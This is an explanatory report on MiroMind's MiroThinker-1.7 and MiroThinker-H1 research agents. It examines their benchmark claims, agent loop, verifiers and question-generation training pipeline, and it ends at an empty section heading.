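# MiroThinker-1.7 and MiroThinker-H1: MiroMind's research agents and the evidence for their scores

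## What MiroMind released and what the tests measure

MiroThinker is a family of AI research agents from the company MiroMind. A research agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly searching the web, reading pages and running code, sometimes over hundreds of steps. In March 2026 MiroMind added three agents. Two of them, MiroThinker-1.7 and the smaller MiroThinker-1.7-mini, have open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. The third, MiroThinker-H1, is a closed system that builds on 1.7 by adding components that check the agent's work, both along the way and at the end. MiroMind's main claim was that H1 scored highest on several hard tests, ahead of the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the time.

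The full MiroThinker-1.7 has 235 billion parameters. The mini version has 30 billion, but only about 3 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word), so it takes far less computation to run than its size suggests. Both are released under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use and modification. Their model card, MiroMind's *MiroThinker*, lists a limit of 300 tool calls per task for each model and a context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) of 256K tokens. The card mentions H1 only as a "proprietary agent" and offers no download for it.

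The launch has two dates, 11 and 16 March. In the Chinese translation of its project README, the introductory page of a code repository, MiroMind (2026) dates the release of 1.7 and 1.7-mini to 11 March and, in the same entry, says H1 beat open and commercial models on two tests. The launch post on the company's website, MiroMind's *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, is undated, but it begins "Today, we release", which fits 11 March better than any later date. The press release and the technical report followed on 16 March. DIGITIMES (2026), a technology news service, dates the announcement to that day, and a Japanese AI news bulletin on the podcast site LISTEN (2026) led with it a day later. The weights and the claim about H1 therefore seem to have been public for several days before the report that explains them.

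MiroMind's launch post and technical report describe H1's results differently. In the launch post, MiroMind wrote that H1 had the best results on BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, "outperforming every major model in the industry", and that it surpassed the leading closed models on both parts of a third test, FrontierScience. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), the MiroMind Team's technical report, puts H1 ahead of the "best open-source and commercial research agents" on the two BrowseComp tests, but claims only strong results on FrontierScience-Olympiad.

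The most widely spread version of the claim names OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as H1's rivals. *MiroThinker H1* (2026), by the marketing firm Davies Meyer, describes a press release in which H1 beats three such models on all three tests, but it replaces GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of the July 2026 generation. A more serious problem is that the technical report's opening chart compares H1 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only on BrowseComp. The chart uses older versions for BrowseComp-ZH and FrontierScience-Olympiad, so it doesn't show that H1 beat the three named models on all three tests.

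MiroMind's founder is Tianqiao Chen, an entrepreneur who became known through the Chinese online-games company Shanda. In a September 2025 press release, MiroMind (2025) called itself an "open-source initiative". When it later announced its phone apps, it called itself a "Global AI frontier lab" with headquarters in Redwood City, California, and a second research base in Singapore.

### What a research agent does

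A basic chatbot answers questions from the information stored in its parameters during training. If the fact it needs isn't there, it can only guess or decline to answer.

A research agent works in turns. In each turn, the model reasons about what information is still missing, makes one tool call and reads the result. The call might be a web search, a request to extract specific information from a page, or a short program that does a calculation. Each turn builds on the previous result, and the agent continues until it has enough evidence to answer or runs out of turns. The full record of turns in one attempt is called a trajectory. MiroMind says its agent makes more than 200 tool calls on a typical BrowseComp question.

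The distinction between chatbots and research agents has blurred. Most commercial chatbots can now search the web, and in its technical report the MiroMind Team lists GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among models that plan, call tools and revise their steps. The team reserves a separate class, "deep research agents", for systems that gather evidence from many sources and build an answer from it, such as OpenAI Deep Research and Claude Research. MiroMind presents H1 as a move beyond chatbots, which is fair as a description of the task, but the rivals in its charts are also agents.

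### From more turns to better turns

MiroMind published its first MiroThinker models in August 2025. Version 0.2, a month later, scored 17.2% on BrowseComp. Version 1.0 brought a large improvement in November and introduced what MiroMind called "interactive scaling", which means training the agent to interact with its environment more often and more deeply so that it can use the results to correct its errors. MiroMind proposed this as a third way to improve language models, since developers had mostly relied on making them larger or giving them longer contexts. Version 1.0 could make up to 600 tool calls on a single task, and its largest model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 47.1% on BrowseComp. In the *MiroThinker v1.0 Technical Report* (2025), that was slightly above the best open rivals, including GLM-4.6 at 45.1%, and well below OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent at 68.9%.

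MiroMind released version 1.5 in January 2026, marketing it for financial forecasting and emphasizing its efficiency. *30B-Parameter MiroThinker 1.5 Unveiled, Challenging the 'Bigger is Better' Mantra* (Sun, 2026) reported that the 30-billion-parameter version had beaten Kimi-K2-Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, on BrowseComp-ZH at a twentieth of the running cost. MiroMind's approach was still interactive scaling. According to Sun, the company wanted a model that checks and revises its work as a researcher does, rather than one that has memorized the internet.

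With 1.7, MiroMind changed its argument. In the launch post it concedes that more turns, tool calls and retries "can deliver quick wins on benchmarks", but says that extra interaction only amplifies noise and compounds errors if the intermediate steps don't move the problem forward. For example, a wrong identification at turn 20 can send the next hundred searches after the wrong person, and their results will stay in the record as apparent evidence. MiroMind argues that developers should scale "effective interaction" instead. That requires a model that makes fewer mistakes at each step, which is the aim of 1.7's training, and a way to catch the mistakes that remain, which is the aim of H1's checking.

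Step quality matters so much because errors compound over a long task. MiroMind wants to build a solver that goes "300 Steps to 99% Certainty". Suppose a task takes 300 steps, every step has to be right, and errors are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will then finish correctly in about 5% of attempts, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. To finish correctly 99% of the time, it could make only about one error in 30,000 steps. Real research is more forgiving, because many searches turn out not to matter and an agent can notice a bad lead and go back. But the agent needs some way to detect that a lead is bad, which is why checking is useful.

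The results across versions partly fit the new argument. MiroMind reported the scores below, which are for the largest model of each version.

| Version | Release | Parameters | Tool-call limit per task | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13 November 2025 | 8B, 30B, 72B | 600 | 47.1% |
| 1.5 | 5 January 2026 | 30B, 235B | 400 | 69.8% |
| 1.7 | 11 March 2026 | 30B, 235B | 300 | 74.0% |
| H1 | March 2026 | closed | – | 88.2% |

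The limit on tool calls halved between 1.0 and 1.7 while the score rose by 27 points, so the gains did not come from longer trajectories. Better steps could explain them, as could better base models. MiroMind trained the 72B model of version 1.0 from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, part of Alibaba's open Qwen series, and the largest 1.5 model from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which is newer and much bigger. Nearly 23 of the 27 points came with that change of base model. The score rose by about 4 points from 1.5 to 1.7, where the model sizes stayed the same, and by another 14 with H1.

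### The three headline tests

MiroMind relies most on a test called BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions, each with a short answer that is hard to find on the web but easy to check. The question writers started from a fact and described it through clues that each fit many things. One of OpenAI's examples asks for the title of a paper from EMNLP, a conference on language processing, between 2018 and 2023, whose first author studied as an undergraduate at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author did so at the University of Pennsylvania. Checking a candidate paper takes a few searches on its authors, but finding one could require searching through thousands of papers and their authors' biographies.

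OpenAI asked the writers to make sure that its models at the time failed each question and that a few simple searches did not turn up the answer. Other writers from the same group then tried the questions without AI and gave up on about 71% of them after two hours of trying. OpenAI's Deep Research product scored 51.5% when the test came out.

A question writer who works backwards from the answer can be sure that it fits every clue, but not that no other answer does, and an agent that finds a second valid answer gets no credit for it. The test is also narrow by design. It measures persistence and ingenuity in tracking down one fact, not whether an agent can work out what a vague question means or write a sound report of several pages.

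BrowseComp-ZH applies the same idea to the Chinese web. Peilin Zhou and colleagues, who also published in April 2025, wrote their questions directly in Chinese because translated questions would still send an agent to English pages, and because Chinese information is scattered across platforms that the usual search engines cover poorly. They too started with a short, checkable answer, such as a name, date or number, and built clues around it. One question describes a form of traditional painting that began in the Yuan dynasty and flourished in the late Qing, that a famous painter supposedly invented after drinking, and that a province added to its heritage list between 2010 and 2015. The answer is *jinhuidui*, a style that imitates a heap of torn and burnt scraps of paper. The test has only 289 questions in 11 subject areas, so each question is worth about a third of a percentage point, compared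 with less than a tenth on BrowseComp.

FrontierScience consists of two very different sets of problems in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI introduced it in December 2025 and published the paper the next month. The Olympiad part has 100 problems by former medallists and coaches of the international science olympiads. Each answer is a number, a formula or a short phrase, and is either right or wrong. The Research part has 60 problems from working scientists, each meant to resemble part of a real research project. One is about nickel phthalocyanine, a ring-shaped dye molecule. The solver has to explain how its aromaticity and absorption of light change when chemists replace certain nitrogen atoms in the ring with carbon groups, and why the resulting hybrids are difficult to synthesize.

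Research problems can't be answered in a single phrase, so each comes with a marking scheme that awards up to ten points for particular facts and steps of reasoning. OpenAI counts a reply as correct if it earns at least seven. The Research part of FrontierScience is much harder than the Olympiad part. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's best model when the test appeared, scored 25% on Research and 77% on Olympiad, so a FrontierScience score is hard to interpret unless the part is named. Both parts mainly test the ability to solve original problems rather than search for information, so a lead here would be evidence of a different skill from a lead on BrowseComp.

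On all of these tests, a second language model marks the agent's answer by comparing it with the reference answer or, for Research, with the marking scheme. Marking short answers mostly involves recognizing that two spellings name the same person, but marking an essay takes much more judgement. MiroMind's own evaluation scripts use an OpenAI model as the judge. They also run a test several times, because an agent that takes a wrong turn early in one run may answer the same question correctly in another. Researchers write the mean score over k independent runs as avg@k. MiroMind's example commands use three runs for BrowseComp-ZH and eight for GAIA.

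GAIA, Humanity's Last Exam and DeepSearchQA also recur in comparisons of research agents. GAIA contains practical assistant tasks that take several steps and sometimes include files. MiroThinker reads only text, so MiroMind first uses GPT-4o to turn images, audio and video into written descriptions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions at the edge of academic knowledge, and MiroMind's software supports a text-only subset of 2,158. DeepSearchQA, from Google, has 900 questions, many of which require a complete list, so an agent has to find every item and know when to stop.

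## How the agents search and check their work

MiroThinker-1.7 is a single language model running in a loop. Software around the model carries out its tool calls and controls how much of its earlier work it can read. H1 adds two verifiers to this loop. MiroMind describes the loop in enough detail for others to rebuild it but covers the verifiers in only two paragraphs. To assess the verifiers, outsiders have to rely mostly on what other researchers have learned from similar systems.

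### The agent loop

The loop follows ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), a common pattern for agents. It has a name for each part of a turn, or step: the model's reasoning is a thought, its tool call is an action, and the result is an observation. In the technical report, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, the MiroMind Team abbreviates these as T, A and O. When the agent reaches step t, its trajectory log holds everything from the earlier steps:

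Hₜ = {(T₁, A₁, O₁), (T₂, A₂, O₂), …, (Tₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ₋₁)}

The model doesn't read this log directly. It reads a shortened version, the effective context Cₜ, which keeps every thought and action but passes each observation through a filter, Φₜ:

Cₜ = {(Tᵢ, Aᵢ, Φₜ(Oᵢ))} for i = 1, …, t − 1

The team calls Φₜ the context operator. It keeps the K most recent observations and drops the rest:

Φₜ(Oᵢ) = Trunc(Oᵢ) if i ≥ t − K

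Φₜ(Oᵢ) = ∅ (nothing) if i < t − K

Trunc cuts off any observation that exceeds a fixed number of tokens. MiroMind sets K to 5 in all its experiments. The model uses the question and the effective context to write its next thought and then its next action. The tool's result goes into the log, and the cycle repeats.

At step 8, for example, the agent can read the results of steps 3 to 7, since 8 − 5 = 3, but no longer those of steps 1 and 2. It can still read all its thoughts and tool calls from steps 1 to 7. If step 2 returned a list of forty papers, and the thought at step 3 named the only two with enough authors to fit the question, the agent still has those two titles at step 8 but not the other thirty-eight. A fact that the model doesn't write down in a thought stays available for only five steps.

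The filter saves a lot of space in the model's context window. If each result took up 2,000 tokens, five results would take up 10,000 tokens, while 300 would take up 600,000, more than twice the window's 256K limit.

In the project README on GitCode, MiroMind says that the agent's next action depends mainly on recent results, and that dropping older ones does not reduce performance. It gives no figures for this there or in the technical report, though anyone who runs the open models can switch the filter off and compare. The news article *LLMs Take Out the Agent's Trash* describes a different view from Xubin Hao and colleagues at the social-shopping company Xiaohongshu. They argue that age is a poor guide to usefulness, since an old result may hold the only copy of a web address that the agent needs later, while a recent one may already be out of date. Their system has a language model decide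 what to keep. MiroThinker avoids part of this problem because its tool calls stay in the context, including the address of every page it has opened. It still loses any address that it saw in a search result but never opened or noted down.

### Tools, turn limits and restarts

MiroThinker has three groups of tools. The search tool sends a query to Google and returns titles, web addresses and short extracts. The page tool takes an address and a description of the information to find. It fetches the page, trying other services if the first one fails, and uses a smaller language model to extract the relevant parts. The code tools let the agent run commands and Python programs, and store files from the web, on an isolated Linux machine. The system prompt that MiroMind recommends in its model card allows only one tool call per message, so the agent cannot run several searches at once.

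With the page tool, the main model usually works from a smaller model's summary of a page. If the smaller model misses a footnote or misreads a date, the mistake enters the record as evidence, and a later check that uses the same tool could repeat it. In its README on GitCode, MiroMind recommends a small model such as Qwen3-14B or GPT-5-Nano for the summaries and says the choice has little effect on performance.

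In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of page-reading model had a large effect in a different agent. When the open model GLM-4.5 searched, accuracy on BrowseComp was 19% with the large model K2 reading the pages and 12% with GPT-4o-mini reading them. Their page reader also chose which links to open and which follow-up searches to run, so its task was harder than that of MiroThinker's page reader. The result doesn't refute MiroMind's claim, but it is a reason to want figures supporting that claim.

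MiroMind's software also handles smaller failures. When a program prints too much text, the software cuts the output and adds a note so that the model can narrow its request. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist or misnames a parameter, the software corrects the call before running it. The example code in the MiroMind model card also repairs broken JSON, the text format that carries a tool's arguments. If the repair fails, the code calls the tool with no arguments.

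The agent has up to 200 turns on most tests and, according to *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, up to 300 on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and DeepSearchQA. But the README's command for DeepSearchQA uses the 200-turn setting, so it is unclear which limit MiroMind used for its reported score.

If the agent runs out of turns, or repeatedly fails to give its answer in the required format, the software discards every thought, action and result and starts a new episode with only the question. MiroMind allows five restarts, so a single BrowseComp question can take up to 1,800 turns over six episodes, six times the model card's limit of 300 tool calls per task. In the last episode the agent has to answer even if it runs out of turns again, and the software falls back on the best intermediate answer it can find in the trajectory.

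MiroMind restarts the agent from scratch because a long failed attempt fills the context with stale material that could bias the next one. But the agent also loses its record of dead ends and may explore them again. A larger problem is that the loop has no separate check on whether the answer is right. It restarts only if the answer is missing or malformed, so if the agent settles on the wrong person at turn 40 and reports that name in the correct format, the run ends there.

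### H1's local and global verifiers

The local verifier works during the search. MiroMind argues that an agent normally follows the path to which its model assigns the highest probability, which leads to habitual thinking on hard problems. The agent then keeps trying to confirm its first guess instead of testing it. The local verifier prompts the agent to explore more widely and to gather selected feedback from its environment.

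Zeng and colleagues reproduce a BrowseComp question on which such a prompt changed the agent's search. The agent had to identify a 1990s cartoon in which a soap opera actor voiced a character with several heads. Other clues concerned the creators' awards, an album cover and a production company founded in the 1970s. After several searches, the agent answered *Animaniacs*. The researchers then offered it 15 more searches and encouraged it to try other approaches. It went back to the clues and added the 1970s production company to its query.

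This technique, called budget forcing, raised GLM-4.5's accuracy on BrowseComp from 19% to 27% after one round. Several rounds raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy from 8% to 18%, but too many made results worse. Even a fixed prompt to keep looking can therefore help an agent that stops too early. A local verifier should improve on this if it can identify when another path is worth exploring.

The global verifier works on the whole attempt. It organizes the evidence the agent has collected and checks whether there is enough. If not, the system has the agent fill the gaps or make a new attempt. This continues within a set computing budget, and the system then chooses the answer with the most complete and reliable evidence. In its launch post, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, MiroMind says that this makes the "best-supported answer" win, "not the most confident one". For the cartoon question, that would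 mean choosing an obscure title with a source for every clue over a famous one with sources for only two.

MiroMind leaves out most of what an engineer would need to build these verifiers. It doesn't say whether they are separate models or MiroThinker-1.7 with different prompts, whether or how it trained them, or whether they can search the web themselves. It also doesn't explain how the global verifier scores evidence or how many candidate answers it compares. It gives H1's computing budgets as 16 and 64 times a baseline it doesn't define.

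MiroMind also describes the local verifier in several ways. According to the introduction to the technical report, it evaluates and refines individual steps. According to the section on H1, it prompts the agent to explore. In the launch post, MiroMind suggests that it filters out steps that add no information. One component could do all three, but a judge that scores each step would be built very differently from a standing instruction to consider alternatives.

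Other groups have published more about how their agents check their work. In *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), the verifier is a separate agent with its own web tools. It checks the results of sub-tasks as well as the final answer, and the system redoes any step that fails. The developers use this setup to produce training examples from which a single agent can learn to correct itself.

Zeng and colleagues publish their verifier's full prompt. The verifier lists every condition in the question, searches for evidence on each one, and divides the number it confirmed by the total. A candidate answer that meets four of five conditions scores 0.8. This measure is crude because all conditions count equally, and one with no evidence lowers the score as much as one that the evidence contradicts. But readers can see exactly what the score means, which they can't do for H1.

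### How errors compound

MiroMind's slogan of 99% certainty over 300 steps requires about 99.997% accuracy per step if errors are independent and nothing repairs them. No one expects that of a language model, so the agent would have to fix errors along the way. If it gets 99% of steps right by itself and a local verifier catches and fixes half of the errors, the chance of completing all 300 steps correctly rises from 5% to 22%. If the verifier catches and fixes 90% of errors, the chance is 74%. To reach 99%, it has to catch and fix about 99.7% of them and never make a correct step wrong.

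Shorter chains also help. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, an agent that needs only 50 steps finishes correctly 61% of the time without repairing any errors. MiroMind reports in its launch post, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, that checking substantially reduces the number of steps, so H1 may benefit from both repair and shorter chains.

These figures all assume that every step has to be right, but MiroThinker-1.7's results make that unlikely. It scores 74% on BrowseComp with more than 200 tool calls per question, so if every call had to be right, its accuracy per call would have to be about 99.85%. If only 20 of the 300 steps are critical, an agent that gets each critical step right 99% of the time succeeds 82% of the time. A local verifier would then help most at those steps, such as when the agent commits to a candidate.

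### Choosing among several attempts

The global verifier can raise accuracy by choosing well among several attempts. Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 30% of the time and makes five independent attempts. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, but the system has to return a single answer. Picking one of the five at random still gives 30% accuracy. Picking the most common answer gives 54% if no two wrong answers are ever the same. Only a verifier that always recognizes the right answer can reach 83%.

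BrowseComp suits this approach because its answers are easy to check. Zeng and colleagues found that GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to check it on BrowseComp, compared with 48 and 9 on BrowseComp-ZH. They also found that much of the benefit of repeated attempts is lost without a good way to choose among the answers. When K2 tried each BrowseComp question 16 times, it found the right answer at least once for about 34% of them, but the most common answer was right for only about 12%.

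In practice, attempts by the same agent are not independent. A restart clears the agent's context, but the model, the search engine and the question stay the same, so whatever misled the agent once may mislead it again. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a quarter of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, its average is still 30%, but the chance that five attempts include a right answer is 56%, compared with 83% if it succeeded 30% of the time on every question. In real data, GLM-4.5 answered 16% of questions correctly with one attempt, and at least one of 32 attempts was right for 67% of questions. With independent attempts, that figure would have been above 99%.

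Verifiers also make mistakes. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, tested three verifiers on an agent's answers to GAIA questions that require web browsing. The agent and the verifiers all ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The published percentages correspond to 90 answers, of which 42 were wrong. A model judge without web search rejected 6 of the wrong answers. An agent that could search rejected 20 wrong answers and 3 right ones. DeepVerifier, the researchers' own system, rejected 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones.

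The table below applies these error rates to the five attempts, assuming the system picks at random among the answers its verifier accepts, or among all five if the verifier accepts none. The last column uses the mix of easy and hard questions described above.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Final accuracy, independent attempts | Final accuracy, correlated attempts |
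|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30% | 30% |
| Plain model judge | 86% | 100% | 33% | 31% |
| Agent with web search | 52% | 94% | 43% | 36% |
| DeepVerifier | 29% | 79% | 52% | 40% |
| Perfect verifier | 0% | 100% | 83% | 56% |

With correlated attempts, the best real verifier in the table raises 30% to 40%, a useful gain but far below the 83% given by the simplest calculation. The table underestimates the benefit in one respect, because a verifier that grades answers on a scale can prefer a strong candidate to a barely acceptable one. Newer models should also make fewer mistakes than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025. But the table's figures are calculated as if the verifier judged each answer independently. If the same wrong answer turns up three times, a verifier that accepts it once will probably accept it again.

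More attempts can't make up for a weak verifier. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that if a system keeps trying until its verifier accepts an answer, its accuracy approaches the verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. For DeepVerifier and an agent that is right 30% of the time on every question, the precision is 54%. Accuracy already reaches 52% with five attempts, so even a thousand would add only two points.

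Grading answers on a scale can produce ties. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) covers Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. A perfect verifier choosing among all the runs on the test's public leaderboard would solve 98.9% of the tasks, but ordinary model judges often can't choose between two complex solutions because they give both the same score. If H1's global verifier compares candidates that all have some supporting evidence, it needs to make finer distinctions than these judges do.

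### When model verifiers help and when they fail

The strongest outside support for H1's approach comes from Zeng and colleagues, who tested verifiers on 100 BrowseComp questions. Choosing the most common answer from eight GLM-4.5 attempts gave 35.7% accuracy. Using 32 attempts raised this to 40.8% but took about 560 more tool calls. Having a verifier score the original eight attempts, then weighting the votes by those scores, gave 45% with only about 100 more calls.

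Combining longer searches, more attempts and repeated checks raised GLM-4.5's score from 19% to 54% and that of Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent, from 43% to 69%. With only 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, but these gains are too large to be due to chance. They make H1's 14-point lead over MiroThinker-1.7 on BrowseComp plausible for a system that makes several attempts and checks them.

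The same researchers found almost no benefit on xbench-DeepSearch, a Chinese test of search skills, where checking the eight answers raised GLM-4.5's accuracy from 67.6% to 68.0%. One question on that test asks for the maximum number of context tokens in an OpenAI coding agent as of a certain date. Confirming the answer, 192k, takes about as much searching as finding it. A BrowseComp question comes with a list of clues that a verifier can check one by one, but many real research questions have no such list. Someone who asks why a company's profits fell can check individual facts in the answer, but has no set of conditions that identifies the right explanation. Success on BrowseComp is therefore weak evidence that a verifier would help as much in ordinary research.

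The choice of verifier model also matters. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models on nine tests of logic, mathematics and knowledge. They measured the gain from a verifier as its precision minus the answering model's accuracy. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when a model from a different family checked them. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more likely one was to accept the other's mistakes.

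Newer reasoning models benefited especially little from checking themselves, perhaps because they already do so while solving a problem. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their outputs. MiroMind built MiroThinker-1.7 on Qwen3, so if H1's verifiers are the same model with new prompts, they would be expected to add only a small gain, based on these results.

However, Lu and colleagues tested models that had to judge answers by reasoning alone. They found that factual questions were harder to verify than mathematics, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't confirm it. A verifier with web search can look the fact up. In Zeng and colleagues' BrowseComp experiments, GLM-4.5 and K2 both improved when they checked their own answers with search tools. Tongyi DeepResearch was the best searcher in the study but a poor verifier, so the researchers had GLM-4.5 check its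 answers. MiroThinker-1.7 is also a specialized search model and may share this weakness, but MiroMind doesn't say which model checks its work.

How a verifier divides up its task also matters. Wan and colleagues found that an agent asked to check a whole answer tended to solve the problem again from scratch and make the same errors. DeepVerifier first summarizes the trajectory and compares it with a list of common failures, then asks up to three narrow questions, such as whether a particular source supports a particular claim. The researchers based the list on 555 errors from failed attempts. Most concerned the search for sources, such as relying on the wrong evidence or using queries that were too general. Reasoning errors came next, including drawing conclusions too early. This supports MiroMind's decision to check work during the search, since a bad source near the start can cause errors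 in the steps that follow.

Sending an agent back to try again has diminishing returns. When Wan and colleagues fed DeepVerifier's criticism back to the agent, accuracy on GAIA rose from about 52% to 60% by the fourth round, then slipped to 59% by the tenth. On BrowseComp it rose from 5% to 10% after two rounds and ended at 9%. The agent fixed many wrong answers in the early rounds. Later, fewer fixable ones remained, but the verifier still rejected some right answers, which the agent then changed to wrong ones. H1's global verifier can also send the agent back for more work, so it needs a good rule for when to stop, but the only limit MiroMind mentions is the computing budget.

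The hardest questions pose a further problem, which *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) expresses in a formula. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

Ψ = (1 − α)ε / ρ

where α is the chance that an attempt is right, ε is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and ρ is the chance that it accepts any given attempt. Take a verifier that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the agent is right 30% of the time, 19% of accepted answers are wrong. If it is right only 1% of the time, 91% are wrong. An answer that passes after a long series of failures therefore deserves less trust than one that passes immediately. Human experts who rechecked accepted solutions to mathematics problems found this pattern in practice, and model judges underestimated how often the verifier had been wrong.

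Adding more judge calls doesn't reliably solve this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports an experiment with eight model judges and mathematics problems. A single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted 51% of wrong answers and 93% of right ones. A majority vote over nine calls accepted slightly more of each, 53% of wrong answers and 96% of right ones. The nine calls lowered the highest precision the system could reach on 61% of the problems, although the average over all problems hardly changed.

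Repeated checks worked better for Zeng and colleagues. When they averaged the scores from four checks of each answer, K2's accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH rose from 31% to 36%. They attribute the improvement to less noise in the scores. It probably also helped that each check included a new web search, which could find evidence the others had missed, whereas the mathematics judges all read the same solution.

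## How MiroThinker-1.7 was trained

MiroMind first generates questions that take long searches to answer, then uses them to train an existing language model. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* gives a formula for each of the four training stages but omits quantities such as the amount of data and computing used, so outsiders can understand the method but not reproduce the training. MiroMind still explains this training more fully than it explains H1's verifiers.

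### Writing questions that need long searches

An agent can't learn to search for a hundred turns from questions it can answer with one search. People can write harder questions, as OpenAI's writers did for BrowseComp, but this is slow and expensive, and training requires far more questions than a test does. MiroMind therefore uses two pipelines to generate hard questions automatically.

The corpus-based pipeline supplies most of the questions for the early stages. It draws on collections of linked documents, such as Wikipedia and the research-paper catalogue OpenAlex. The software picks a starting document, follows its links to a small group of related ones and extracts facts that connect them. A language model combines several facts into a question. The method comes from version 1.0. In describing that version, MiroMind said it also made the facts vaguer, for example by changing "Paris"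 to "a European capital" and a date in March 2023 to "in the spring of the 2020s".

This pipeline is fast and covers many subjects, but MiroMind has little control over how hard the questions are. A question may draw on four documents and still contain one clue that is enough to find the answer.

The second pipeline, WebHop, produces fewer questions and controls them more tightly. It starts from the answer, which becomes the root of a tree. The software adds entities that have a checkable relation to the answer, then further entities that have a checkable relation to those. The depth of the tree sets the number of steps that the solver has to work through. Here is a small tree, made up as an illustration rather than taken from MiroMind's data:

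- Clifton Suspension Bridge (the answer)
  - Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer who designed it
    - SS *Great Britain*, a ship that Brunel also designed
  - Hungerford Suspension Bridge, whose chains went into the Clifton bridge
    - Charing Cross station, whose railway bridge replaced the Hungerford bridge

The root comes from an existing knowledge base, but WebHop finds the other entities by searching the live web. It skips encyclopedias because MiroMind wants facts that go beyond its curated collections and resemble what the agent will encounter in use. For instance, the fact about the chains might come from a local historian's website.

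WebHop then checks every level of the tree. A search agent receives the lower entities and has to narrow the one above them to a few candidates. Given Charing Cross station, it should find the bridge that once stood on the route into the station. The check on the root is stricter, because a language model receives a table of facts with the answer's name removed and has to identify the answer from the entities directly below. Only one structure by Brunel contains chains from the Hungerford bridge, so this tree passes. If a tree fails, the software discards it before spending money on the remaining steps.

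Next, WebHop disguises the clues at the ends of the branches. The name SS *Great Britain* leads straight to Brunel, and the ship is in Bristol, like the Clifton bridge. The software therefore replaces the name with a description and asks a language model what the description refers to. "An iron steamship towed home from the Falkland Islands in 1970" would probably fail, since a model could recognize the ship. "A nineteenth-century steamship that is now a museum" fits several ships and should pass. Charing Cross can become "a London railway terminus".

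Finally, a language model turns the tree into a question: "An engineer designed a nineteenth-century steamship that is now a museum. Which of the engineer's bridges contains chains from an older bridge that made way for a railway into a London terminus?" To prevent shortcuts, MiroMind lets the model use only facts that lie along the branches. Brunel also designed the Hungerford bridge, but no branch joins the two, so the question can't use that fact.

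WebHop confirms that the named entities point to the right answer before it makes some of them vaguer, and MiroMind describes no later check that the finished question still has only one answer. Even the check on the root shows only that a model found the intended answer and doesn't rule out others.

MiroMind then orders the questions from easy to hard by having search agents of different strengths try them. Questions that weaker agents can solve go to earlier stages, such as supervised fine-tuning, while those that stronger agents fail go to later ones, such as reinforcement learning. The share of WebHop questions also rises as training proceeds. But strong agents will also fail questions with wrong or ambiguous reference answers, so the sorting could concentrate faulty questions in the last stage.

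*REDSearcher* (2026), a paper on another open research agent, describes a safeguard against this. The agent's developers keep a question only if a strong agent reaches the intended answer in at least one of several attempts, and drop it if that agent finds a plausible alternative. People checked 500 of the resulting questions, and a little over 85% passed. MiroMind gives no error rate for its own questions.

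### Mid-training on single turns

MiroMind started from Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. The first training stage, mid-training, is new in version 1.7, and MiroMind calls it "central" in its launch post, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*. Before the model has to handle hundreds of turns, mid-training teaches it to handle one well. MiroMind had reason to want this because version 1.0 called its tools more often after reinforcement learning, and MiroMind found some of the extra calls redundant or of little use.

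In some training examples, the model sees only the user's question and learns to write a plan and the first tool call. MiroMind uses a model to judge these plans. The judge classifies each question, for instance as mathematics, a multi-hop puzzle or a simple lookup, and applies criteria for that category. It rejects plans that copy the question into the search box, pack too many conditions into one query, guess the answer too early or search too narrowly. If a plan fails, the software generates another, and it drops the question after a fixed number of failures.

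For the Clifton question, a good plan would first list steamships that are now museums, then look up their designers. A plan that started by searching for the question's full text would fail, as would one that assumed from the start that the engineer was Brunel, even though that guess is right.

Other examples train the model to handle the middle of a task. MiroMind takes a trajectory that ended in a correct answer, picks one turn and has an improved version written. In the new turn, the model might weigh the evidence so far, choose a tool or summarize partial results. MiroMind sometimes replaces parts of the earlier context with summaries, so that the model learns to work from an incomplete record, as it must when it can no longer see its older search results.

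In both cases the model learns from a single target turn, yₖ, given the context C that comes before it:

Mid-training loss = −E[log π(yₖ | C)]

Here π is the probability the model gives to the target turn, and E is the average over all examples. Training lowers the loss by making the target more probable. For a single token, the loss is 2.3 at a probability of 10% and 0.7 at 50%. MiroMind also mixes in general instructions and factual material so that the model doesn't lose its other skills.

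Because the loss covers one turn at a time, the model doesn't have to imitate the weaker turns around it. That doesn't establish whether this stage caused 1.7's gains, and MiroMind's own account of them varies. In the model card for the smaller *MiroThinker 1.7 mini*, the company credits an "enhanced post-training pipeline" and doesn't mention mid-training.

### Copying expert trajectories

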